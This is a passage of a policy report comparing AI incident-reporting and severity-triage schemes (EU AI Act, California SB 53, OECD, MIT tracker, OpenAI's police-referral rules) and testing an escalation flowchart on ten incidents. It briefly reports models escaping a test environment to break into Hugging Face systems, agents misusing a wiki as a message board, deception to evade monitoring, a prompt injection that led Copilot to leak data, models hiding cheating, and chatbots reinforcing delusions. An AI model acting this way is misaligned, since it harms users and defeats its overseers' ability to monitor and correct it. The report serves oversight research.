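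This would work only under conditions much like those for sending an ambulance. The employee needs the account name and the time of the conversation to find the right logs, just as an ambulance crew needs an address. The company must have kept those logs, and someone with permission to read them must be on duty. Privacy rules may limit what that person can open or tell the mother, a problem that medical call centres also have when the caller isn't the patient.

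The logs can show that the chatbot gave the advice, but not whether the son followed it, so someone may still have to phone or visit him.

Other receivers can't check a company's logs right away, if at all. A public database has no access to them, and a regulator would have to request them. If the son had run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, no company would have a record of the conversation, and the mother would have to get hold of the computer to look for one.

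In some cases the records exist but no single one shows the harm. The entry for one rejected job applicant may contain an ordinary score, and an investigator would have to compare thousands of applicants to learn whether the software was unfair. That could take months. If the receiver first gave the report a middling priority, as a dispatcher might for an unknown patient, the report could keep that priority until the investigation was over.

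## How are AI incident reports sorted by severity now?

In emergency medical dispatch, callers answer scripted questions, and their answers determine the call's priority. A woman calling about her husband's chest pain doesn't need to know that a cold sweat affects that priority. Under most rules for AI incidents, lawmakers define a class of grave events, and the company that built the system decides whether an event belongs to it before anyone else sees a report. Schemes can be compared by who answers the questions, what they are asked, what severity grades exist and what action follows.

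### What counts as serious in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for loans. Under Article 73, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any serious incident to a regulator in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to interpret each one.

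| Outcome in the Act | The Commission's draft reading |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes a hospital stay, temporary impairment of a body function or a serious psychological illness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes damage that requires rebuilding, or the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale |
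| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that makes it unfit for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

The Act creates no duty to report anything less than a serious incident, so there are only two grades, reportable and not reportable.

Breaches of rights are the hardest outcome to judge. The Act doesn't say a breach must be serious, but the Commission interprets it that way, because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. Yet the same draft's examples of indirect harm include a single loan refused because of a wrong credit score. A provider that hears of one such refusal has to guess whether there are many more.

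The provider also has to judge the cause. An incident counts if the harm would probably not have happened without it, but the Commission excludes harm from users' own unexpected errors.

Some of the most serious events are reported under other laws. If the hospital dosing program in the earlier example counts as a medical device, the provider would report a patient's death under the rules for those devices and use Article 73 only for a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission applies the same limit to AI that helps run power, water, gas and traffic networks, because operators already report disruptions under other EU laws. This leaves few cases for the Act's own rule on infrastructure.

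### Deadlines in place of priorities

The EU sets different reporting deadlines for different outcomes. A voluntary code of practice sets separate deadlines for providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

| Event | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
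| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement across several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, and providers of high-risk systems are supposed to report immediately. The deadlines don't rank events by severity, since a provider has five times as long to report a death as a disrupted power grid. One possible reason is that a disruption can still spread, so other authorities need to know sooner. The MPDS levels similarly mix urgency with other considerations.

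The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If a provider used its full ten days to report a death, the authority could act 17 days after the provider learned of it and still be on time. The provider must meanwhile investigate and correct the problem, so people at risk don't depend entirely on the authority. Reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warned at a workshop in May 2026 in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It also warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, though its members have an obvious interest in longer ones.

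The Commission sensibly says that if a provider can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, it should send an incomplete report and add to it later. Emergency dispatchers also act without waiting for missing answers.

Another rule protects the evidence. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The Commission counts software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. A company that wants to patch a dangerous fault immediately therefore has a good reason to report it without delay.

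### When the European duty begins

According to *How to report serious AI incidents*, by the law firm OlarteMoure, the Commission's draft form for these reports has five sections, beginning with administrative details and information about the system. The form and the guidance went out for consultation in September 2025. Searches up to early December 2026 found no final version of the guidance, and the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft.

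It is not entirely clear when the duty to report serious incidents starts to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the expected date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment made in July 2026, postpones the parts of the Act that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those parts now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment does not explicitly postpone Article 73, which contains the reporting duty.

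*Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, says the Act's remaining provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. Read literally, the reporting duty began then too. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those systems aren't in force yet. Latvijas Banka gives the later dates for the reporting duty as well, which seems the practical reading.

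The Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under the amendment, when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, most reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority.

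### Reports about general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission published a template for them in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine things it asks for:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
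4. the model involved
5. the evidence of the model's role
6. what the provider has done or plans to do
7. what the provider recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs and any failed safeguards
9. related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The initial report covers the first seven. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The provider can group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

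Asking the provider for a recommendation makes sense because the provider usually knows more about the model than the AI Office does, although a dispatcher would never ask a caller which crew to send. The template also gathers far more information than a dispatcher could in a phone call. But none of its nine items is a severity grade, and no answer leads to a particular response. According to act legal, a report's detail should match the severity of the incident, which the provider again has to judge.

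Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 show how much the definition affects which incidents must be reported. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable under the Act.

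In the other incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, compares this with the four outcomes and concludes that it was not a serious incident. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a few unwanted posts on an abandoned wiki are not serious harm to property. No regulator has ruled on the question, but his reading is convincing. OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks before Reuters reported it. The company then acknowledged that it needed to disclose more.

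The AI Office can ask for more information than the template requires. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. A form about a single incident can't provide the total number of incidents.

### California's critical safety incidents

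California's law covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
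- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

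The amount of harm required therefore varies widely. A single injury is enough if the developer loses control of the model, and the deception rule requires none. That rule is close to an always-escalate trigger, a listed type of event that gets top priority whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. But the developer still has to decide whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk, and two competent engineers could easily disagree about that.

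Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit applies only to critical safety incidents, so this law doesn't require developers to report other kinds of imminent danger.

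The Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal where developers can submit reports confidentially. Members of the public can use it too, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. By law, the reporting form must ask for four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
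- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The question about reasons is a strange one to put to a member of the public, like asking an emergency caller to explain why the patient deserves a Delta code. Someone whose brother was hurt after following a chatbot's instructions can describe what happened, but has no way to know how much computing power was used to build the model or whether its developer had lost control of it.

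The form has no severity grades, and the law sets no deadline for the state to act. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

Outsiders can't yet see how this works in practice. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office doesn't have to produce annual summaries until 2027, according to the text of the statute published by Counsel Stack. Those summaries will combine the incidents and remove names. They will cover only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so readers may learn little from them about what the public sent in.

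### Databases that grade incidents afterwards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly cause harm. It defines a serious AI incident in nearly the same words as the EU, but counts a breach of rights only if the breach is serious, as the Commission's draft does. Its common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare their records.

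The OECD's public monitor applies a simpler scale to news reports. Software writes a short explanation and fills in a field called "severity". OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) has the grade "AI incident" because users and businesses had already lost data. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) has the grade "AI hazard" because no harm had occurred yet. In these two entries, the field records whether harm has happened, but doesn't distinguish the loss of one file from the loss of a company's entire database.

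The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a much finer scale. It takes reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to rate each incident for ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind of harm gets three ratings from 0 to 5. The direct rating is for immediate harm, the indirect rating for secondary harm and the inferred rating for further harm that the report suggests. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the June 2026 version, which had 1,498 incidents and 44,940 ratings.

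A 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew got a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for direct malicious content. Separate ratings preserve information that a single grade would lose. But they don't come with a rule for combining the 30 numbers, which someone would need to decide which report to open first.

Giudici and colleagues calculate an index of how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive ratings. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, and malicious content lowest, at 0.359. They suggest that harms with high scores may deserve closer examination, but caution that a high score does not in itself mean greater severity.

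The caution deserves more weight than the suggestion. If every incident had the lowest positive rating for environmental harm, in all three ways, the index would be 0.462. The actual index is almost the same because hardly any incidents involved serious environmental harm. Another measure in the same paper, which rises as ratings move up the scale, reverses the order for direct harm, putting malicious content first and environmental harm last. Anyone who used the first index to set priorities would start with the harms that the tracker rates as mildest.

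### Guidance and forms without grades

The American standards agency NIST plans to update its existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI. Its new recommendations on misuse and malfunctions will focus on harm to national security and public safety, according to Raunak and Cihon. Their examples range from help with a bioweapon to a chatbot that encourages delusions or self-harm. An organisation would presumably respond very differently to these two incidents, but the plan doesn't include a severity scale.

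The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has a single blank text field for "incident type and severity level". It doesn't list the possible levels or include questions for choosing one. Other fields record facts that could help determine severity, including how many people the incident affected and how long it lasted. By contrast, the form has checkboxes for legal compliance, such as whether people received the required notices. Two employees could enter identical facts, rate the severity "high" and "moderate", and both have filled in the form correctly.

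### What developers publish

AI developers have published more about security flaws than about harm to users. Microsoft's severity classification for vulnerabilities in AI systems has four grades, from critical to low. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click on something. An engineer can check which grade applies by trying the attack. Much as in a dispatch script, the grade depends on an observable answer. But the scale is built around attacks, so it is little help when nobody has attacked the system.

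OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. The framework has a section on detecting and triaging critical safety incidents, followed by investigation and external reporting. Its risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These tiers are used to assess what models could do, which is a different task from sorting incident reports.

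After the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and can cover events that fall below the legal thresholds, but the developer still decides what to disclose.

### The flagged user in Tumbler Ridge

Developers also have to sort reports about their users. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed what to do and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to the Wall Street Journal, but OpenAI decided not to.

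On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of them were at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

The company said it had referred users to the police only if they posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its reviewers had found no credible or imminent plan in the conversations. Under this rule, reviewers had to establish from what the user had typed that a danger was both likely and close in time. If they couldn't tell, they didn't refer the user. By contrast, an emergency call-taker who can't tell whether an unconscious patient is breathing assumes a cardiac arrest.

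The police might have been better able than OpenAI to interpret the conversations, because they had previously been to the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. OpenAI's reviewers couldn't be expected to know this. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given the police the conversations to consider alongside that history.

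The ban ended the conversations on that account but did little to reduce the danger. OpenAI later discovered that the shooter had opened a second account. The company had a strong response for an imminent threat and a weak one for everything else, with no intermediate step such as a follow-up review.

In late February, OpenAI described its changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. It had made its criteria more flexible so that reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Specialists in mental health and behaviour would help assess difficult cases, and the Canadian police would have a direct contact at the company. OpenAI added that it would have referred the account under the new rules.

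That is weak evidence that the new threshold is better, because OpenAI already knew how this case had ended when it described the rules. A lower threshold will also refer more harmless people to the police, and OpenAI has argued that needless referrals can distress young people and their families. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how many users OpenAI now refers and how many of them the police consider dangerous.

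California's law would not have required a report even if it had been in force in June 2025. Nobody had been hurt at that point, the model was under its developer's control, and a user writing about violence is not one of the four kinds of incident.

### Scripts and definitions

The table compares the schemes by the same four points.

| Scheme | Who answers | What they are asked | Grades | What follows |
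|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | Whether the event is a serious incident, then a five-part form | Reportable or not | Report in 2, 10 or 15 days; authority acts within 7 more |
| EU, general-purpose models | Provider | Whether the event is a serious incident, then nine items | Reportable or not | Report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then regular updates |
| California | Developer or member of the public | Four items, including why the event qualifies | Critical or not | State reviews developers' reports and may review others |
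| OECD monitor | Software, from news reports | Whether harm has happened | Incident or hazard | Public entry |
| MIT tracker | Language model, from database reports | Ten kinds of harm, each in three ways | 0 to 5 for each | Public data |
| Virginia form | Staff handling the incident | Mostly open questions | None specified | Staff record their response |
| Microsoft, vulnerabilities | Security staff | What an attacker can do, and what the victim has to do | Four, from critical to low | Helps decide which flaws to fix first |
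| OpenAI, police referrals in 2025 | Company reviewers | Whether the risk is credible and imminent | Refer or not | Police referral, or only a ban |

Only Microsoft's scale works much like a script, and it covers only security flaws. A small part of the EU's two schemes is scripted, since the type of harm sets the deadline once the provider has decided that an incident is serious. California's law, the OECD's categories and OpenAI's old referral threshold are definitions that someone has to interpret. The MIT tracker has fixed categories but no rule for turning its ratings into a priority. Virginia's form leaves even the grades to whoever fills it in. NIST has not yet published its guidance.

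## Which AI harms do escalation rules miss?

Definitions like these are hard to judge until someone applies them to real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, using their own flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. That decision comes later than a dispatcher's first questions. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health, banking and aviation. They kept eight and applied them to ten incidents to see where the rules failed. They say nobody had tested rules for escalating AI incidents on real cases before.

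### Eight gates and three outcomes

An assessor applies the criteria in order, and each one determines whether the incident moves on to the next. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means others should get a warning or some support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Gate | Question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | A confident no means discard |
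| 2 | Is the system in scope? | No means discard |
| 3 | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack confirmed control of the system? | Any yes means escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | Yes means judging them together |
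| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category? | No means going straight to gate 6 |
| 5b | Has harm in any one category reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Yes means escalate |
| 6 | Does the spread of harm across borders need an international response? | Yes means escalate, though some spreading harm leads only to an alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Yes means escalate |
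| 8 | Has a near miss exposed a serious weakness that other systems may share? | Yes means alert, no means discard |

At gate 1, the assessor also records how confident they are. If confidence is low, the incident stays in the process while someone looks for more evidence. Nobody has to establish whether anyone meant to cause harm, because that is rarely clear so early.

At gate 4, how recent the related incident must be depends on what the two incidents have in common. The limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour, such as flattering the user, in different models. Gate 5a uses the ten kinds of harm in the MIT tracker as its categories.

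The assessor judges whether harm is permanent by asking whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state and repair the effects on society. Answering the first question may take hours and the last may take years, so the assessor starts by assuming the worst case that fits the initial report.

The paper leaves unclear whether severity alone is enough to escalate an incident. In the flowchart, level 4 harm leads straight to escalation, but a summary in the shorter version of the paper also requires the harm to spread across borders. If the hospital dosing program from the earlier example killed ten patients at the only hospital that used it, the incident would require an international response under the flowchart but not under the summary.

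Gate 6 has no minimum severity. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough, so a fault that exposed one email address in France and one in Germany would qualify for escalation. Many AI products have users in several countries, so this rule could cause a great deal of overtriage.

### What happened to the ten incidents

| Incident | Result | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | 5b |
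| Grok users made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | 6 |
| Moltbook left a database of AI agents' accounts exposed | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbots appeared to harm users' mental health | Escalate | 6 |
| An AI agent attacked a software maintainer in a blog post | Alert | 8 |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | 1 |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | 2 |
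| OpenAI did not warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI | Escalate | 5b |
| A network linked to the same agency planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5b |

None of the ten set off gate 3. The always-escalate triggers are a main feature of the framework, but the test shows only how they would work in hypothetical variants.

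The military case shows that the two versions of the paper conflict at gate 2. In the longer version, Gomez and colleagues say that the framework excludes no domain and that every incident involving AI should continue. In the shorter version, they say that it adds no exclusions but follows those in existing law, which often leaves out military systems. They discarded the case, although they estimated its severity at level 5, the highest of the ten. They suggest a route for referring such incidents elsewhere.

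### Three incidents, gate by gate

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a China-linked group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent did most of the work, from finding weaknesses to extracting data, and people stepped in only at key points.

Gomez and colleagues were highly confident that AI played a part (gate 1), and no exclusion applied (gate 2). Anthropic had kept control of the model and disrupted the campaign, so gate 3 did not apply. They found no related earlier incident (gate 4). They identified damage to infrastructure and privacy (gate 5a) and rated it level 4 (gate 5b), which meant escalation.

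This is the path in the paper's appendix. Elsewhere, Gomez and colleagues write that the case triggered immediate escalation, or that it crossed a red line in California's law. The appendix is right about gate 3, because the facts they give don't fit any of the four kinds of incident in the statute. Nobody stole the model's weights, Anthropic did not lose control of it, and they report no deaths or billion-dollar losses. The deception came from the hackers, not the model. The level 4 rating is also debatable, because it counts break-ins as damage to infrastructure, and spies usually want the systems they enter to keep working.

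The second case began in January 2026, when researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database in under three minutes. The database belonged to Moltbook, a platform where AI agents have accounts. The researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. An intruder could have impersonated the agents, some of which had financial permissions. Moltbook secured the database within hours of learning that it was exposed.

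Gomez and colleagues had only low to medium confidence at gate 1, because the case was close to an ordinary security failure. It was in scope, met no always-escalate trigger and matched no earlier pattern. They found harm to privacy and finances at gate 5a but rated it level 2 or 3 at gate 5b. They answered no at gates 6 and 7. At gate 8 they judged that malicious use could have caused level 4 or 5 harm and that other agent platforms might have the same weakness, so the result was an alert.

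The low rating assumes that no criminal got in before Wiz did. Moltbook's access logs could settle this, but Gomez and colleagues list it among the facts they lacked. They rated a variant in which thieves had used the tokens for financial transactions at severity level 4 or 5. They therefore treated an unknown as a no, which emergency call-takers avoid doing when they are unsure about a patient's breathing.

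The answer at gate 6 is also odd. If exposing the email addresses was a harm at gate 5a, that harm almost certainly affected people in more than one country, so the rule as written would escalate the case.

The chatbot case does not centre on a single event. Gomez and colleagues cite an October 2025 OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly half a million people, showed warning signs such as psychosis or mania. Lawsuits, news stories and clinical case reports also describe hospital stays and deaths.

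At gate 1, the assessors had medium confidence, because nobody can say whether a particular user would have become ill without the chatbot. No exclusion or always-escalate trigger applied. At gate 4, they grouped the cases because chatbots from different companies share a tendency to agree with users and reinforce their emotions. They identified physical harm and harm to rights at gate 5a.

The paper contradicts itself about gate 5b. The appendix gives the whole group a severity of 4, citing the deaths, the hospital stays and the half a million users. According to the main text, no single category reached level 4, because the detailed criteria for that level describe tangible outcomes. Those criteria do not cover distress, emotional dependence or a distorted sense of reality. The case scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining them. The general description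 of level 5 mentions death, but the reported deaths presumably did not count towards severity because it was so hard to show that a chatbot had caused them.

The case narrowly escalated at gate 6 instead. OpenAI's figure is a worldwide total and most of the confirmed harm comes from American reports, so the assessors had little direct evidence of harm in a second country. They inferred it from the chatbots' worldwide use. Gate 6 also escalates harm that is still spreading across borders and can't be undone, and here the assessors did count the deaths.

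### Waiting until someone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues trace under-detection to four habits in how people write these rules. One is requiring confirmed harm, as most of the EU's and California's rules do. If thieves copy a powerful model's weights, the developer may find out within hours, but the thieves will use the model on computers the developer can't monitor. By the time investigators connect an attack to the stolen model, nobody can take the copies back.

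They would escalate without confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Their precedent is the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks.

For most outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must report it. Officials skip these questions for smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza. A country must report even one case of these diseases, however mild, within 24 hours of assessing it, and does not have to confirm the cause first.

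The AI triggers are harder to apply than this list. A laboratory can identify smallpox, but an assessor has to judge whether a chatbot gave "expert-level" help with a weapon, and experts could disagree about that for days. The wording on control is better because developers must escalate if they lack *confirmed* ability to correct or shut down the system, even if they are only unsure whether they can.

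The triggers also come too late in the flowchart. In the ricin case, the authorities had seized precursor chemicals, but there was no public evidence on whether the accused, a doctor who already knew some toxicology, had used AI. Investigators or OpenAI held any chat history. Under the rule for gate 1, this uncertainty should have kept the case open. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case, then asked whether the gate needs a "hold for investigation" status. If a chatbot had helped him produce ricin, gate 3 would have applied at once, but the case never reached that gate.

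The shorter version of the paper misstates California's law in a way that weakens the paper's argument. It says that stolen weights become a critical safety incident if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. The statute contains two definitions, and the one that mentions property belongs to the section protecting whistleblowers. The definition for reports to the state covers only death or bodily injury, as the longer version says in one place. If criminals used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

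Gomez and colleagues also sometimes treat 50 people and $1 billion as the law's general thresholds, but those figures only define a catastrophic risk. They are right that the binding rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The EU's voluntary code is a partial exception, since its five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights apparently applies even without a known victim.

### Who sees the event and who sees the harm

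Developers have the conversations, the logs and their own safety assessments, but they rarely learn what happened to a user afterwards. A psychiatrist who admits a delusional patient sees the harm, but may never see the weeks of conversation that came before it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and argue that it justifies mandatory reporting, because the companies that can see most of the dangers have the least incentive to report them.

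*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases rely on published information, which usually leaves out an agent's browser history and written reasoning. It describes how security testers put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot agent to reveal private data without the user's knowledge. The victim of a real attack like this would have no reason to report anything. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that run agents to keep activity logs and other records for investigators.

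Such records are not always reliable, though. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat led it to hide its bad behaviour. The company that holds the logs may also not have built the model, as with Moltbook.

Mandatory reporting by developers would supply only part of the missing information. Three of the four database incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Government analysts, journalists and outside auditors worked out that the incidents were connected. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working through how each type of incident develops and asking who could observe each stage. This seems a sensible check before writing a trigger, since a company can't act on facts that only a hospital has.

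### Harm that no single report shows

The second cause of under-detection is judging each incident alone. At the peak in January 2026, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues think an assessor might rate a single image at level 2 or 3. They rate all the images together at level 3 in the appendix, but at level 4 or 5 in the discussion. The case escalated anyway, because regulators in at least 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations.

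EU financial firms already have to combine computer failures that share a root cause before deciding whether to report them as major. Gate 4 uses the same idea, but an assessor can apply it only if they know about the other incidents. A company can spot a repeated fault in its own product, but finding the same behaviour in several companies' models would take a central body with access to all their reports.

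Some legal thresholds are also hard to measure. To apply the EU's rule on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant legal obligations, decide what would breach each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. A company that never sees its users' medical outcomes will find it difficult to measure "serious harm to a person's health".

Precise numerical thresholds are easier to apply but can miss some harms. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a cyber breach affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls far below the thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They prefer the EU's thresholds for financial firms, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or a cost of €100,000. A bank can check these against its own records, but it is much harder to set a numerical threshold for emotional dependence.

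The remaining cause is treating a standing condition as an event. A standing condition is continuing harm across a large population, with no clear start or end. At Gate 6, assessors check whether harm is still building up across borders, and for a chatbot with users around the world the answer could be yes every day. People would soon ignore assessors who escalated the harm every day, but nobody would notice it getting worse if they never escalated it.

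Gomez and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic researchers looked through 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that might distort a user's values, actions or view of reality. The potential for severe distortion appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A yes-or-no gate would have produced the same result throughout that year. Gomez and colleagues would escalate when the rate or severity rises abnormally, which requires someone to decide first what is normal.

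### When the same output does more harm

The severity scale also does not account for who is harmed. Nearly 10% of the Grok content recovered by the research group AI Forensics showed minors in sexual activities, but the fact that they were minors did not raise the severity score. The user's condition matters too, since a chatbot that agrees with a strange belief may amuse one user and worsen another's psychosis.

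Gomez and colleagues propose rating incidents as more severe when the people affected are vulnerable. They point out that some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, and could use these flags when assessing incidents. MPDS similarly gives chest pain a higher priority from the age of 35. Gomez and colleagues don't say how much to raise the severity, but one extra level would have moved both the Grok images and the chatbot cases from level 3 to level 4, enough to escalate them at gate 5b.

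Account flags would work better for chatbots than for deepfakes. The children in the Grok images were usually not the people making the requests, so a flag on the user's account would not have identified them. The assessor would have to look at who appears in the image. Even for chatbots, a flag is only a guess about the user's age or health, and using it to grade incidents raises privacy questions that Gomez and colleagues leave for later work.

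### How good the test was

Gomez and colleagues chose their ten incidents to cover the main risks in the EU's code and some difficult edge cases, so the incidents are not a representative sample of what a receiver would see. Half of them escalated, but that does not indicate how often the flowchart would escalate ordinary reports. The incidents are also not fully independent, because the planted propaganda is part of the wider Russian campaign. The list includes no routine complaint, such as a single refused loan, so the test could not measure how many minor incidents would escalate by mistake.

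Gomez and colleagues wrote the rules, chose the incidents and answered the questions themselves, and no independent raters checked their answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they want to repeat the exercise with policymakers, developers and members of the public. Their text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the chatbot harm reached level 4, which suggests that this is a serious problem.

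The test had no reference standard, because nobody outside the team had decided beforehand which incidents should escalate. Nobody can therefore calculate the flowchart's sensitivity or its rate of undertriage. The test also covered only the new flowchart, so it doesn't show how many incidents the EU or California rules would miss. The case against those rules rests mainly on their wording. Much of it is convincing without a test, because a law that requires an injury plainly doesn't cover a theft that hasn't injured anyone yet.

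The flowchart would need considerable changes before someone could use it to sort new reports. The person who reads a worried parent's first message usually can't tell whether other countries are affected or whether the harm is permanent. Gomez and Machado describe the aim as identifying incidents that need cross-border coordination, so a discarded incident may still be urgent for someone closer to it.

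Gomez and colleagues cite Tumbler Ridge as an example of the danger of waiting for confirmed harm, but they exclude it at gate 1 of their flowchart because ChatGPT was a way of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. Excluding it is defensible if the question is whether governments need to coordinate. But an OpenAI employee reading the ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 had to decide whether to call the Canadian police, and the flowchart has no gate for that decision.

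## Can many weak reports reveal a harm that no single report shows?

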